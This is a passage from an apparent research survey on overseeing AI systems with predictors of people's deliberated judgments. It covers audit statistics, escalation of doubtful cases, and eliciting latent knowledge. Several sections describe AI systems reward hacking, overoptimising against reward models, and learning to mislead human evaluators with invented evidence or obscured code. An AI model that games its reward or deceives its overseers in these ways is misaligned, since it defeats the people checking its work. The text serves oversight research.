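However a developer trains the system, people still have to check whether the predictor approves outputs that deliberation would reject. Suppose the system produces a million outputs and people audit a random sample of 1,000, at five hours each. The audits would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work for one person, compared with 2,500 years to deliberate on all million outputs.

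Now suppose that one output in 1,000 is a failure that the predictor wrongly approves, such as a program with a hidden security hole. Each audit has a 99.9% chance of landing on some other output, so

P(audits find no failure) = 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37

About 37% of the time, the audits miss all 1,000 failures. They become much less useful still when failures are rarer.

| Wrongly approved failures | Number in a million outputs | Chance that 1,000 audits find none |
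|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99% |

Even if 1,000 audits find no failures, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, which would allow up to about 3,000 failures in the million. If the true rate is one in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 audits, or 15,000 hours, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

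Auditors use their time better if they check only the outputs that the predictor approved. If the predictor rejects half of all outputs, the wrongly approved failures are twice as common in the remaining half, and the chance of missing them all falls to about 14%. However, the developer then learns nothing about good outputs that the predictor rejected. These figures are correct only if auditors recognise every failure they see. If they overlook one in five, the original 37% chance of missing every failure rises to 45%.

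People can make random checks within a single output too. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a conference schedule. If it has 50 requirements and violates one, checking a random requirement has a 2% chance of exposing the fault. This holds however the AI system produced the schedule, whereas a failure rate estimated from past audits applies only to similar outputs. More checks make a faulty schedule less likely to pass, but they also make it more likely that someone rejects a sound one by mistake. If people carry out each check correctly 98% of the time, a faultless schedule passes 20 checks in a row only about 67% of the time. The method suits schedules and proofs, whose parts people can check separately, but it is harder to apply to a question such as whether a piece of advice was wise.

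Developers can also use audits to compare AI systems. *AutoEval Done Right* applies prediction-powered inference to this task, for example to rank language models by people's choices between pairs of answers.

### Forecasting a researcher's verdicts

People can also make the predictions. Ozzie Gooen's *prediction-augmented evaluation* starts with a trusted evaluator who has too little time, such as someone who scores research papers very thoroughly. Other people forecast her score for every paper, and she then scores a random 10% of them. The forecasters don't know which papers she will score, so they have a reason to forecast all of them carefully, and their accuracy on the papers she scores is a guide to how far to trust their other forecasts. If she would otherwise have spent four hours on every paper, she can now spend 40 on each one she scores in the same total time. Once there are enough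 forecasts, a machine learning model could learn to make them. In *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel*, Gooen considers how to divide a budget between forecasting and evaluation, and suspects that there are ways to spend less on the evaluators.

*Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes an exploratory study from 2019 that tried a version of this. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking claims in books, chose ten claims from a history of industrialisation in Europe. She spent three minutes on a first estimate of each one's accuracy. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research, knowing that she would examine only a random selection. She researched eight of the ten claims in six hours.

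The study scored forecasts on a logarithmic scale where 0 is perfect. The average forecast of 19 people interested in forecasting scored about −0.5, roughly the score for giving a 70% chance to an event that then happened. Van Nostrand's own first estimates scored about −4, comparable to giving such an event a 5% chance. The group's average therefore predicted her slow judgments far better than her own quick estimates did. Online crowdworkers also scored about −4, but they had less time and didn't know whose verdicts they were predicting.

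The study covered only eight claims and had one evaluator, and its organisers present it as exploratory. They suspect that much of the improvement may have come simply from making the forecasts less certain. Van Nostrand also saw the forecasters' sources, but not their opinions, before she reached her verdicts, which may have brought them closer to the forecasts.

Getting a forecast from the whole group also cost an estimated 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly. Most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each claim, so a smaller group might have been cheaper. A language model would cost far less than 19 people, but the study did not test one.

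### Sending doubtful cases to people

In random audits, reviewers spend most of their time on outputs that turn out to be fine. A developer can instead use the predictor's judgments in clear cases and *escalate* doubtful ones to people for deliberation. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argues that delay is usually a safe choice for an AI system that recognises its own uncertainty. Exceptions include emergencies such as brake failure, when a driver must immediately swerve one way or the other.

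Escalation is worth its price when

p × harm > cost of deliberation

where p is the chance that the predictor has wrongly approved a harmful output, and people would catch the mistake. At the wages in GDPval, five hours of deliberation cost about $240. If a wrong approval would do $10,000 of damage, the developer should escalate every case in which p is above 2.4%. If it would do $10 million of damage, the threshold falls to 0.0024%, or about one in 42,000. No developer could easily verify that a predictor's probabilities are accurate at that level. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate in a group of cases is below the threshold would take about 125,000 audits without a single failure.

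With a fixed budget, escalating doubtful cases to people can find many more failures than random audits. Suppose a predictor wrongly approves 1,000 failures among a million outputs, and 100 of them are among the 1,000 outputs it is least sure about. People who review those 1,000 outputs find all 100 failures, whereas a random audit of the same size would find one on average. But nobody reviews the other 900 failures, because the predictor is confident about them. The review also provides no evidence that they exist, because the failure rate among doubtful cases doesn't reveal the rate among confident ones.

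A predictor is confidently wrong when a bad output has all the features that the predictor has learned to associate with good ones. This can happen because its raters shared a mistake, or because the output is of a kind that did not exist when they made their judgments. Training a system to score well with the predictor can produce more such outputs. Even if a perfectly calibrated predictor gives 950,000 outputs a 99.9% chance of being acceptable, about 950 of them will be unacceptable.

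Randomly auditing confident cases helps little when failures are this rare. With 200 audits, the chance of finding any of the 900 remaining failures is only about 17%. When the stakes are high, Arbital recommends that the overseer sometimes make the system consult a real person even when it already has the right answer, so that it also consults one when it is confident but wrong. A developer can afford to pay $240 for deliberation every time an action could do $10 million of damage.

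## When people deliberate and still get it wrong

Sending a doubtful case to people helps only if they judge it correctly. A predictor that forecast slow judgments perfectly would also reproduce every mistake people still make after deliberating.

### A camera that misleads

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system contains a model that predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge samples of this footage, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the system carries out plans whose predicted footage would look good to them. If a plan lets a thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake, people approve it because the footage looks perfect.

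To predict that footage correctly, the first model must have represented the swap somewhere in its calculations. Developers could try to extract this information by training a *reporter*, an addition to the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People would label only cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. Christiano and his co-authors describe two reporters that this training could produce. A *direct translator* puts what the model has worked out about the vault into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as its answer.

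| What happens | Camera shows | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | Diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

The two reporters give the same answers in the first two kinds of case, so labels from those cases can't favour either. If the training data includes some cases of the third kind, their labels favour the human simulator. Suppose people misjudge 50 cases out of 10,000. The human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator's correct answers in those 50 cases are counted as errors.

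A predictor of slow judgments is a human simulator by design. That suits a developer who wants to forecast opinion, but it is dangerous when the developer uses the forecast to check whether the diamond is safe. Deliberation reduces the danger because people who study the footage for a day will spot some fakes they would have missed in a minute, but it doesn't help with fakes they would miss however long they looked.

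Christiano and colleagues consider several remedies and find a problem with each. One is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then write the labels. If the camera software has a hundred weaknesses, the operator knows which one she exploited, while an observer may check only three others and find nothing wrong. But a reporter could fit these labels by simulating an observer who checks all hundred, and it would miss an attack that relied on physics nobody understands. Another remedy is to use AI assistance, such as debate or iterated amplification, to teach people what the model has learned. This may take far more resources than training the model did. A future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far fewer resources to train than one that could also explain why a protein folds as it does.

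Developers could also reward reporters for properties that a human simulator might lack. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding answers that are hard to predict or that change when the model's internal state changes. But a human simulator could earn both rewards by using that internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities a person would consider.

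These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a remedy if they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails. They also say it is not obvious which reporter ordinary training would produce. The weak-to-strong experiments offer only limited hope that training would produce the direct translator, because their supervisors were small language models rather than people.

### Working back from a mistaken rating

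Even a mistaken rating would be informative if a developer knew what the evaluator had wrongly believed. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give the example of a simulated robot hand that moved in front of a ball without grasping it. Evaluators watching the video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball, so they rewarded it. Ordinary training would credit the reward to hovering in front of the ball. Lang and Forré propose crediting it to grasping, because that is what the evaluators thought they saw.

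In their theory, an evaluator's rating is a sum over the features she believes an output has:

rating = Σ (believed strength of feature) × (value she places on it)

The score she would give if she understood the output uses the actual strengths instead of the believed ones. Here is a simplified version of their example about computer programs, with invented ratings.

| Program | What she believes | Her rating | What is true | Score by her own values |
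|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | It works | 3 | It works but has a security hole | −2 |
| B | It works but has a security hole | −2 | The same | −2 |

Her rating of A shows she values a working program at 3, and her rating of B shows she values a security hole at −5. A developer who knows she missed the hole in A can therefore correct her rating from 3 to −2. Without B, her ratings would fit any value for security holes, including a positive one, and a system trained on the corrected ratings might learn to insert security holes.

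Deliberation can therefore be useful even if people don't find every security hole, as long as they find some and the developer knows which ones they missed. But the method fails for any fault that nobody notices. It also corrects only mistaken beliefs about the output, so if the evaluator doesn't care about security when she should, the method will reproduce her indifference.

The hardest part is finding out what she believed. Lang and Forré suggest using a capable language model's internal state to represent what is true of a program, and a second version of the model to represent what a person would notice. The second version could be the same model with an instruction to think like a typical human evaluator, or a less capable copy saved earlier in training. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and ran no experiments. The approach would make good use of a human simulator,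 but it would also need another model that understands the program correctly and whose internal concepts can be translated into human ones.

### Twenty minutes of research

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can catch an AI system's mistakes when they know it is right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Each question had two possible answers, and the topics were contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or surgery, and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Few participants would have known the answers beforehand.

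In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, three of which the AI system had answered correctly. They spent about seven minutes on each, mostly talking to the system. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by always accepting its answer. Half of them first read the system's arguments for both possible answers. This made no clear difference overall, though in an exploratory analysis it improved accuracy on the questions the system had got wrong.

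The second study allowed much more deliberation. It paid 106 freelancers $17.50 a question to answer 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer (again right 75% of the time), and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
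| People with GPT-4's answer | 74% |
| People with GPT-4's answer and its list of points | 73% |
| Ten people with neither | 73% |

After up to 1,700 hours of research, people were slightly less accurate than GPT-4, the system they were checking. On average, the research roughly doubled the odds they gave to the right answer. But trusting GPT-4 more would also have raised that average, since GPT-4 was usually right, and participants did become more confident in its answers even when those were wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people took evidence for any part of GPT-4's argument as support for its conclusion. Offering the later participants $15 for each correct answer did not prevent this.

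The ten people who never saw GPT-4's answer are too few for a firm comparison, and their accuracy ranged from 50% to 90%. Still, independent judgments can be more useful than equally accurate ones influenced by the system. If a person is right 73% of the time, GPT-4 is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on about 62% of questions and both be right on about 89% of those. Their disagreements would also show which cases need more work. Someone who defers to GPT-4 provides neither benefit. Where the task allows, developers collecting slow judgments about an AI system's answers should therefore have people reach a verdict before they see the answer.

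These results also cast doubt on an earlier, more encouraging study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data on factual questions, they found people were less likely to be right after a longer exchange with the chatbot. Many may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. That strategy becomes less useful as AI systems come to know everything their users know.

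### One adviser or two

Debate might help because each AI system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Researchers usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Early results were mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts that short debates in 2022 did not help people answer questions about a text they hadn't fully read. In 2023, debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Zhang and colleagues note that many mistakes in the 2023 consultancies arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. A larger study in 2024 used language models as judges and found that, when no text was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer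 directly.

Two newer experiments recorded what people believed before they heard any arguments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged factual claims about the disease in sessions of about 11 minutes, with 448 sessions for each format. Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgments on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

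| Topic | Format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Science and technology | Debate, then a weighted vote by several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped in both experiments, and consultancy did not. But after debate, three in ten judgments about COVID-19 and about four in ten about science and technology were still wrong. The larger gain in the second experiment also started from a low baseline. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit carries over to related questions, but accuracy on those questions rose only from 50.6% to 58.4%, and the increase was not statistically significant.

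In the COVID-19 sessions, a single adviser (consultancy) could sway judges toward or away from the right answer. Only 49% of judges who started with the right answer still had it after the adviser argued against it, while 75% of those who started with the wrong answer changed their minds when the adviser argued for the right one. Consultancy also left judges worse calibrated than debate did, with a squared error of 0.335 compared with 0.231. Always saying 50% would give an error of 0.25, so even after debate, the judges' stated confidence was only slightly more informative than a constant guess.

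Language models are unreliable substitutes for these human judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues gave language models personas resembling their human judges. After debate, the models were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people. Rahman and colleagues present this as promising for oversight, but it is a fault when the goal is to predict people's judgments, because an accurate imitation would repeat their mistakes.

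More capable AI systems may also be harder to judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games, including debate, in which oversight succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Who is in the room

Group discussion can spread individual mistakes as well as correct them. When Carro and colleagues had panels of similar judges deliberate, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority adopted the right one, even when the correct minority had been more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. A predictor trained on the verdicts of similar judges would learn to predict that judges who were right will give up their answer.

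Speaking order can also matter. Carro and colleagues had debaters write at the same time, because their earlier work suggested that judges may favour whoever speaks second. In a group, the first speakers can have more influence. Suppose 15 people each have a 70% chance of privately reaching the right answer. If they vote in secret, the majority is right about 95% of the time. Now suppose they speak in turn, and everyone goes along with an answer once it is two votes ahead. The group then settles on the right answer only about 84% of the time, because two early mistakes can lead everyone who speaks later to repeat them. Deliberative polls reduce this risk by collecting final opinions in private questionnaires.

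The wording of a question also influences answers, and whether discussion removes that influence depends on who takes part. In experiments published in 2003 by the political scientists James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson, people read articles that presented an issue in different ways. The effect on their opinions lasted when they discussed the issue with people who had read the same article, but disappeared when the group included people who had read a different one.

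The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long warned of *group polarisation*, in which discussion pushes a group further in the direction it already leaned. He thinks this happens mainly because members of a like-minded group hear mostly arguments for one side, and because they adjust their positions to keep the good opinion of the others. He, David Schkade and Reid Hastie brought together 63 people from two cities in Colorado to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Groups from liberal Boulder became more liberal on all three issues, and groups from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative. The opinions they gave anonymously shifted in the same way, so they weren't just saying what the group wanted to hear.

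Fishkin's deliberative polls often show the opposite, as when Republicans and Democrats moved closer together at America in One Room. He credits design features such as randomly mixed groups, balanced materials and no joint verdict. The two findings are compatible because the Colorado groups were deliberately made up of like-minded people. Talking with opponents may matter too, since the gap between the parties did not shrink in DeliberationBench.

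Part of the dispute is about what each side measures. Suppose a group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans rates a proposal from 0 to 10. Before the discussion, Democrats average 8 and Republicans 5. Afterwards, they average 8.5 and 7.5. The gap between the parties has shrunk from 3 points to 1, which is depolarisation. But the group's average has moved further from the midpoint, from 6.5 to 8, which is polarisation in Sunstein's sense. To forecast such a discussion, a developer needs to know who will be in each group, and a predictor trained on mixed groups may not work for like-minded ones.

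### Questions without an answer key

In all the experiments on judges in debate and consultancy, researchers could count mistakes because the questions had known answers. Nobody has a known answer to whether a country should allow assisted dying, or how frank a chatbot should be with a grieving user. One response is to treat the verdict people reach after deliberating as the right answer by definition.

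There are serious arguments for relying on the judgments people reach after deliberating. People commonly consider their informed opinions better than their first reactions, and regret choices they made in ignorance or haste. Deliberation also corrects factual mistakes that value judgments often rest on, such as a false belief about how many people a law would affect. Habermas argues that a rule is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a free and rational discussion, so fair deliberation is part of what justifies the rule. In practice, an AI system also has to act on somebody's values, and the considered judgment of a representative group seems a more legitimate source than the preferences of the company that built it.

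People who deliberate don't treat their verdict as right by definition. Someone arguing about assisted dying is trying to find out whether it is wrong, and she can believe that her group reached the wrong conclusion. Careful deliberation has also endorsed terrible things. In April 1791, after long debate, the British House of Commons voted 163 to 88 against a bill to abolish the slave trade. Defenders of deliberation can reply that the debate was unfair because enslaved people had no part in it. That is a good reply, but it raises the question of who must take part, since a decision about AI may affect animals and future generations, who cannot attend.

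Another objection is that reasonable procedures can reach different verdicts from the same opinions. Suppose three people have finished deliberating about assisted dying. They agree that a law should allow it only if safeguards would prevent abuse and letting people choose is right in principle.

| | Would safeguards work? | Is it right in principle? | Allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Yes | Yes | Yes |
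| Tom | Yes | No | No |
| Lena | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the group votes directly on the law, the law fails by two to one. If it votes on each question and draws the conclusion that follows, it allows assisted dying. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. Both procedures are reasonable, and the group has no deliberating left to do, since everyone's opinions are settled and consistent. The same problem arises in choosing a voting rule for the Habermas Machine's candidate statements, deciding whom to invite, and wording the briefing.

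A predictor's labels come from real deliberations, whose verdicts depend partly on choices that the organiser could reasonably have made differently. Someone could defend the verdict's authority by appealing instead to ideal deliberation, with unlimited time, full information and everyone represented. All reasonable procedures might then lead to the same verdict, although the discursive dilemma gives some reason to doubt it.

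A deliberated verdict should therefore have more authority if it stays the same when the procedure changes. A developer could put the same value question to mixed groups, using two different briefings and more than one way of counting the votes. If 70% or more support a proposal every time, a predictor trained on those results is forecasting something fairly stable about people's considered values. If support ranges from 40% to 65%, a single forecast of 52% would hide that the organiser's choices determine the outcome. The predictor should then give a separate forecast for each procedure, and people who can be held accountable should choose between them.

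## What happens when an AI system is optimised against the predictions

A predictor can forecast people's verdicts well on ordinary outputs and still fail once a developer trains a system to score well on it. Training favours outputs that score highly, whether they are good or the predictor overrates them. The reward model in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), for example, had learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. Such a flaw has little effect while few responses contain an apology, but a system in training can learn to apologise in every answer.

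### Selecting for errors

Suppose the true quality of a system's outputs, meaning the verdict people would reach after deliberating, is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The predictor's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. Given two random outputs, this predictor scores the better one higher 75% of the time.

Now the system writes 1,000 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called *best-of-n*. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, and the scores have a standard deviation of √2, so

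expected score of the chosen output = 3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.6

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how much of this is real:

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)) = 4.6 × 1/2 = 2.3

Half of the apparent gain is error, but the chosen output is still far better than average. With errors of this kind, searching through more outputs always improves the result.

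That changes if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², for any x of at least 1. Every output is then scored at least one point too high. That shared point doesn't affect the ranking, but one output in 10,000 is scored over 100 points too high.

| Outputs to choose from | Score, normal errors | Quality, normal errors | Quality, heavy-tailed errors |
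|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 0.003 |

Among 1,000 outputs, the largest heavy-tailed error is typically about 40 points, while quality rarely varies by more than a few points. The output with the largest error therefore gets the highest score, though its quality is about average. An ordinary test would not reveal this, because most of the heavy-tailed errors are close together. The predictor picks the better of two random outputs about 80% of the time, more often than the predictor with normal errors.

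Developers usually try to prevent this by penalising a system for moving too far from its original behaviour. They measure this distance with *KL divergence*, which is zero if the system produces every output as often as before. Choosing the best of 1,000 outputs gives a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats, the unit used here. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when errors in the score are light-tailed, meaning very large errors are extremely rare, relaxing the penalty lets the best system reach arbitrarily high quality. When errors are heavy-tailed, some systems can earn arbitrarily high scores despite the penalty while being no better than the original.

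In the example above, about one output in a million has an error over 1,000. A system that produced such outputs 1% of the time would score about 20 points higher on average, with no gain in quality, yet it would be only about 0.08 nats from the original. Choosing the better of two outputs each time would move it further (0.19 nats). The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, which is reassuring, but they warn that future reward models may not. Kwa and colleagues did not test predictors of deliberation.

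### Overoptimisation in experiments

Researchers call it *overoptimisation* when further training raises the predicted score but lowers true quality. Gao and colleagues measured it at OpenAI. Human labels would have cost too much, so a large reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its choices, optimised language models against the proxies, and checked the results with the large model. The true score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fit the true score R:

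best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β), and optimising beyond that point makes the outputs worse. Independent, normally distributed errors cannot produce this decline, so the proxies' errors must have been of a more harmful kind.

More labels helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. If each comparison took five hours of deliberation, 2,000 would take 10,000 hours. Current models probably need fewer labels, since Mallen and Belrose brought out most of a larger model's knowledge of exam questions with 256 labels.

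The problem persists without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a system directly on people's preferences.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the number of labels. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, it grows roughly as

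√min(log M, K)

This is because M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs and give no information about any others. A developer can do no better than pick the best of those 2M, and the largest of many normal draws grows very slowly as the number of draws increases. If the gain is proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, trained much smaller models on them, and chose the best of up to 8,192 responses. The predicted curve fitted closely, although log M fitted almost equally well for the smallest model. The recommended KL limit under their theory is about log(pM), where p reflects how far comparisons on one prompt help with another. Choosing the best of n responses uses about log n − 1 nats, so 1,000 deliberated comparisons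 would justify choosing from roughly 2,700 outputs at most, and from far fewer if the comparisons carry over poorly to new questions. This is a rule of thumb, since the theory assumes normally distributed quality and the experiments used no human labels.

Developers may not notice when true quality peaks and starts to fall. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the two curves they usually watch, reward and KL divergence, look healthy throughout the decline. Developers can detect it only by checking true quality separately.

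### Training that convinces people

Overoptimisation is easier to correct if people can recognise the bad outputs. The experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which evaluators had a few minutes to judge each output, suggested that people may not recognise them. The table gives the results for programming and for two versions of the question-answering task, which used different reward models.

| Task | Source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
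|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Judgments made without a time limit | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions | Users' votes between two chatbots' answers | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | The two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of them. The evaluators were at least as careful with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the question-answering models had learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, and the faulty programs had become harder to read. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for actual correctness, the models improved at the task and misled people much less.

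In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs may account for much of this. The questions were about long stories, but the reward models never saw the stories, so they could reward an answer only for sounding plausible. The model being trained saw only the opening of each story, and GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of these openings as lacking enough information to answer the question. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original study's first author replied that the human judges in earlier work had not seen the full stories either. Those judges, however, had other sources of information.

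Chandna and colleagues repeated the version of the experiment based on chatbot votes, this time using a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had previously stayed near 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to improve, but not why its accuracy originally fell.

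They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two versions, though they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. Given their criticism, the study is weak evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect, and the sizes in the table are probably too large.

A predictor of deliberation could have a similar flaw. A person who deliberates for five hours looks things up, and a predictor that scores an output without those sources is much like a reward model that was not given the story. A system trained on the predictor's scores may learn to sound well researched without being so.

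### Verdicts that arrive late

When a system trained on quick ratings finds a weakness in its reward model, new ratings can expose it within hours if the raters recognise the fault. Correcting a predictor of slow judgments takes much longer. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs a day and people deliberate on ten of them, chosen at random, with each verdict taking a week. If 1% of the outputs use a trick that fools the predictor, people deliberate on one of these about every ten days. If the developer needs ten examples to correct the predictor, collecting them takes about 107 days, during which the system uses the trick in more than 10,000 outputs. With 1,000 quick ratings a day, the developer would have ten examples on the first day.

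If training makes the trick more common, people deliberating will find it sooner, but the developer may then have to discard much of the training. The real consequences of an AI's output, such as career advice, can take even longer to appear. Liang and colleagues avoid this wait by simulating the consequences, but the simulation is also a prediction and may be wrong.

People have also mostly deliberated about ordinary outputs, whereas training pushes a system towards unusual ones with very high scores. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, cite earlier findings that reward models are poorly calibrated at very high scores. The developer therefore has the fewest human verdicts on the outputs that the predictor is most likely to get wrong.

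### Retraining on fresh audits

The obvious remedy is to have people judge the system's latest outputs, then retrain the predictor and train the system again. Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds of this, using a reward model of 7 billion parameters in place of people to give preferences on 1,000 instructions per round. After one round, the true score fell below zero once the KL divergence exceeded about 200 nats, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at high divergence. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

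Two choices made a large difference. Training the reward model on the labels from every round worked better than using only the latest labels or a sample. Restarting the system from its original version each round was also safest, because systems that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. But restarting discards the earlier training and limits how far the system can eventually improve.

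At five hours per comparison, four rounds of 1,000 would take 20,000 hours of deliberation. The simulated labels in the experiment arrived immediately, but if each set of verdicts took a month, the developer would wait four months in total.

### Several predictors that must agree

A developer can train several predictors and reward an output only if all of them rate it highly, for example by using the lowest score as the reward. A bad output then gets a high reward only if every predictor overrates it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that these *ensembles* almost always did better than a single reward model. Using the lowest score prevented overoptimisation completely with best-of-n, but with reinforcement learning it did so only when combined with a small KL penalty.

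Ensembles work less well when their members make the same mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that reward models with separate pretraining made a better ensemble than ones that differed only in their final training, but even the separately pretrained models had similar weaknesses that a system could exploit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of evaluators gave a steadier reward than a single evaluator, but late in training the reward still kept rising while the system's accuracy on mathematics problems fell.

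Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how many independent judges an ensemble is worth. If J judges have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, then

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Four of the judges studied were worth only about 1.5 independent judges, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. In the example with normal errors, averaging four predictors with that correlation would raise the expected quality of the best of 1,000 outputs from 2.3 to 2.5, while averaging four independent predictors would raise it to 2.9. Even an unlimited number of predictors with that correlation would raise it to only 2.6.

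Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems. Choosing an answer by the average score of five judges, rather than the score of one, raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 5.8. Choosing by the lowest of the five scores was not clearly better than choosing by the average.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no amount of agreement among judges can rule out a shared error, much as Li and Cai found for weak supervisors. Detecting a shared error requires outside evidence of quality, and if that evidence is noisy, its noise looks like an error that all the judges share. Two independent sources of evidence solve this problem because their noise doesn't coincide. For deliberation, these could be two panels that judge the same outputs separately. But when Afrin and Shihab used their method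 to set a guaranteed limit on the damage, 80 pairs of outputs were too few to give a useful limit, and they estimate that they would need about 100,000.

Running several predictors multiplies the computation needed, but making them different from one another is a greater difficulty. If they all learn from the same few hundred deliberations, they will share the same gaps and any errors that people make after full deliberation. Training each predictor on a different panel's verdicts would make them more independent but leave each with fewer labels.

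### Penalties for uncertainty

Instead of requiring agreement, a developer can subtract a penalty when a predictor is unsure:

adjusted score = predicted score − λ × uncertainty

Suppose output A has a predicted score of 0.80 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and output B has 0.90 with an uncertainty of 0.30. If λ is 1, subtracting the penalty leaves A with 0.75 and B with 0.60, so A ranks higher. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) applies such a penalty during training to keep the system to outputs that the reward model can score with low uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single score with a range of possible scores and derives the appropriate penalty from it. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) builds caution into the reward model itself, by training it to give low scores to the outputs that a system selects to maximise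 its reward, while still fitting the human labels.

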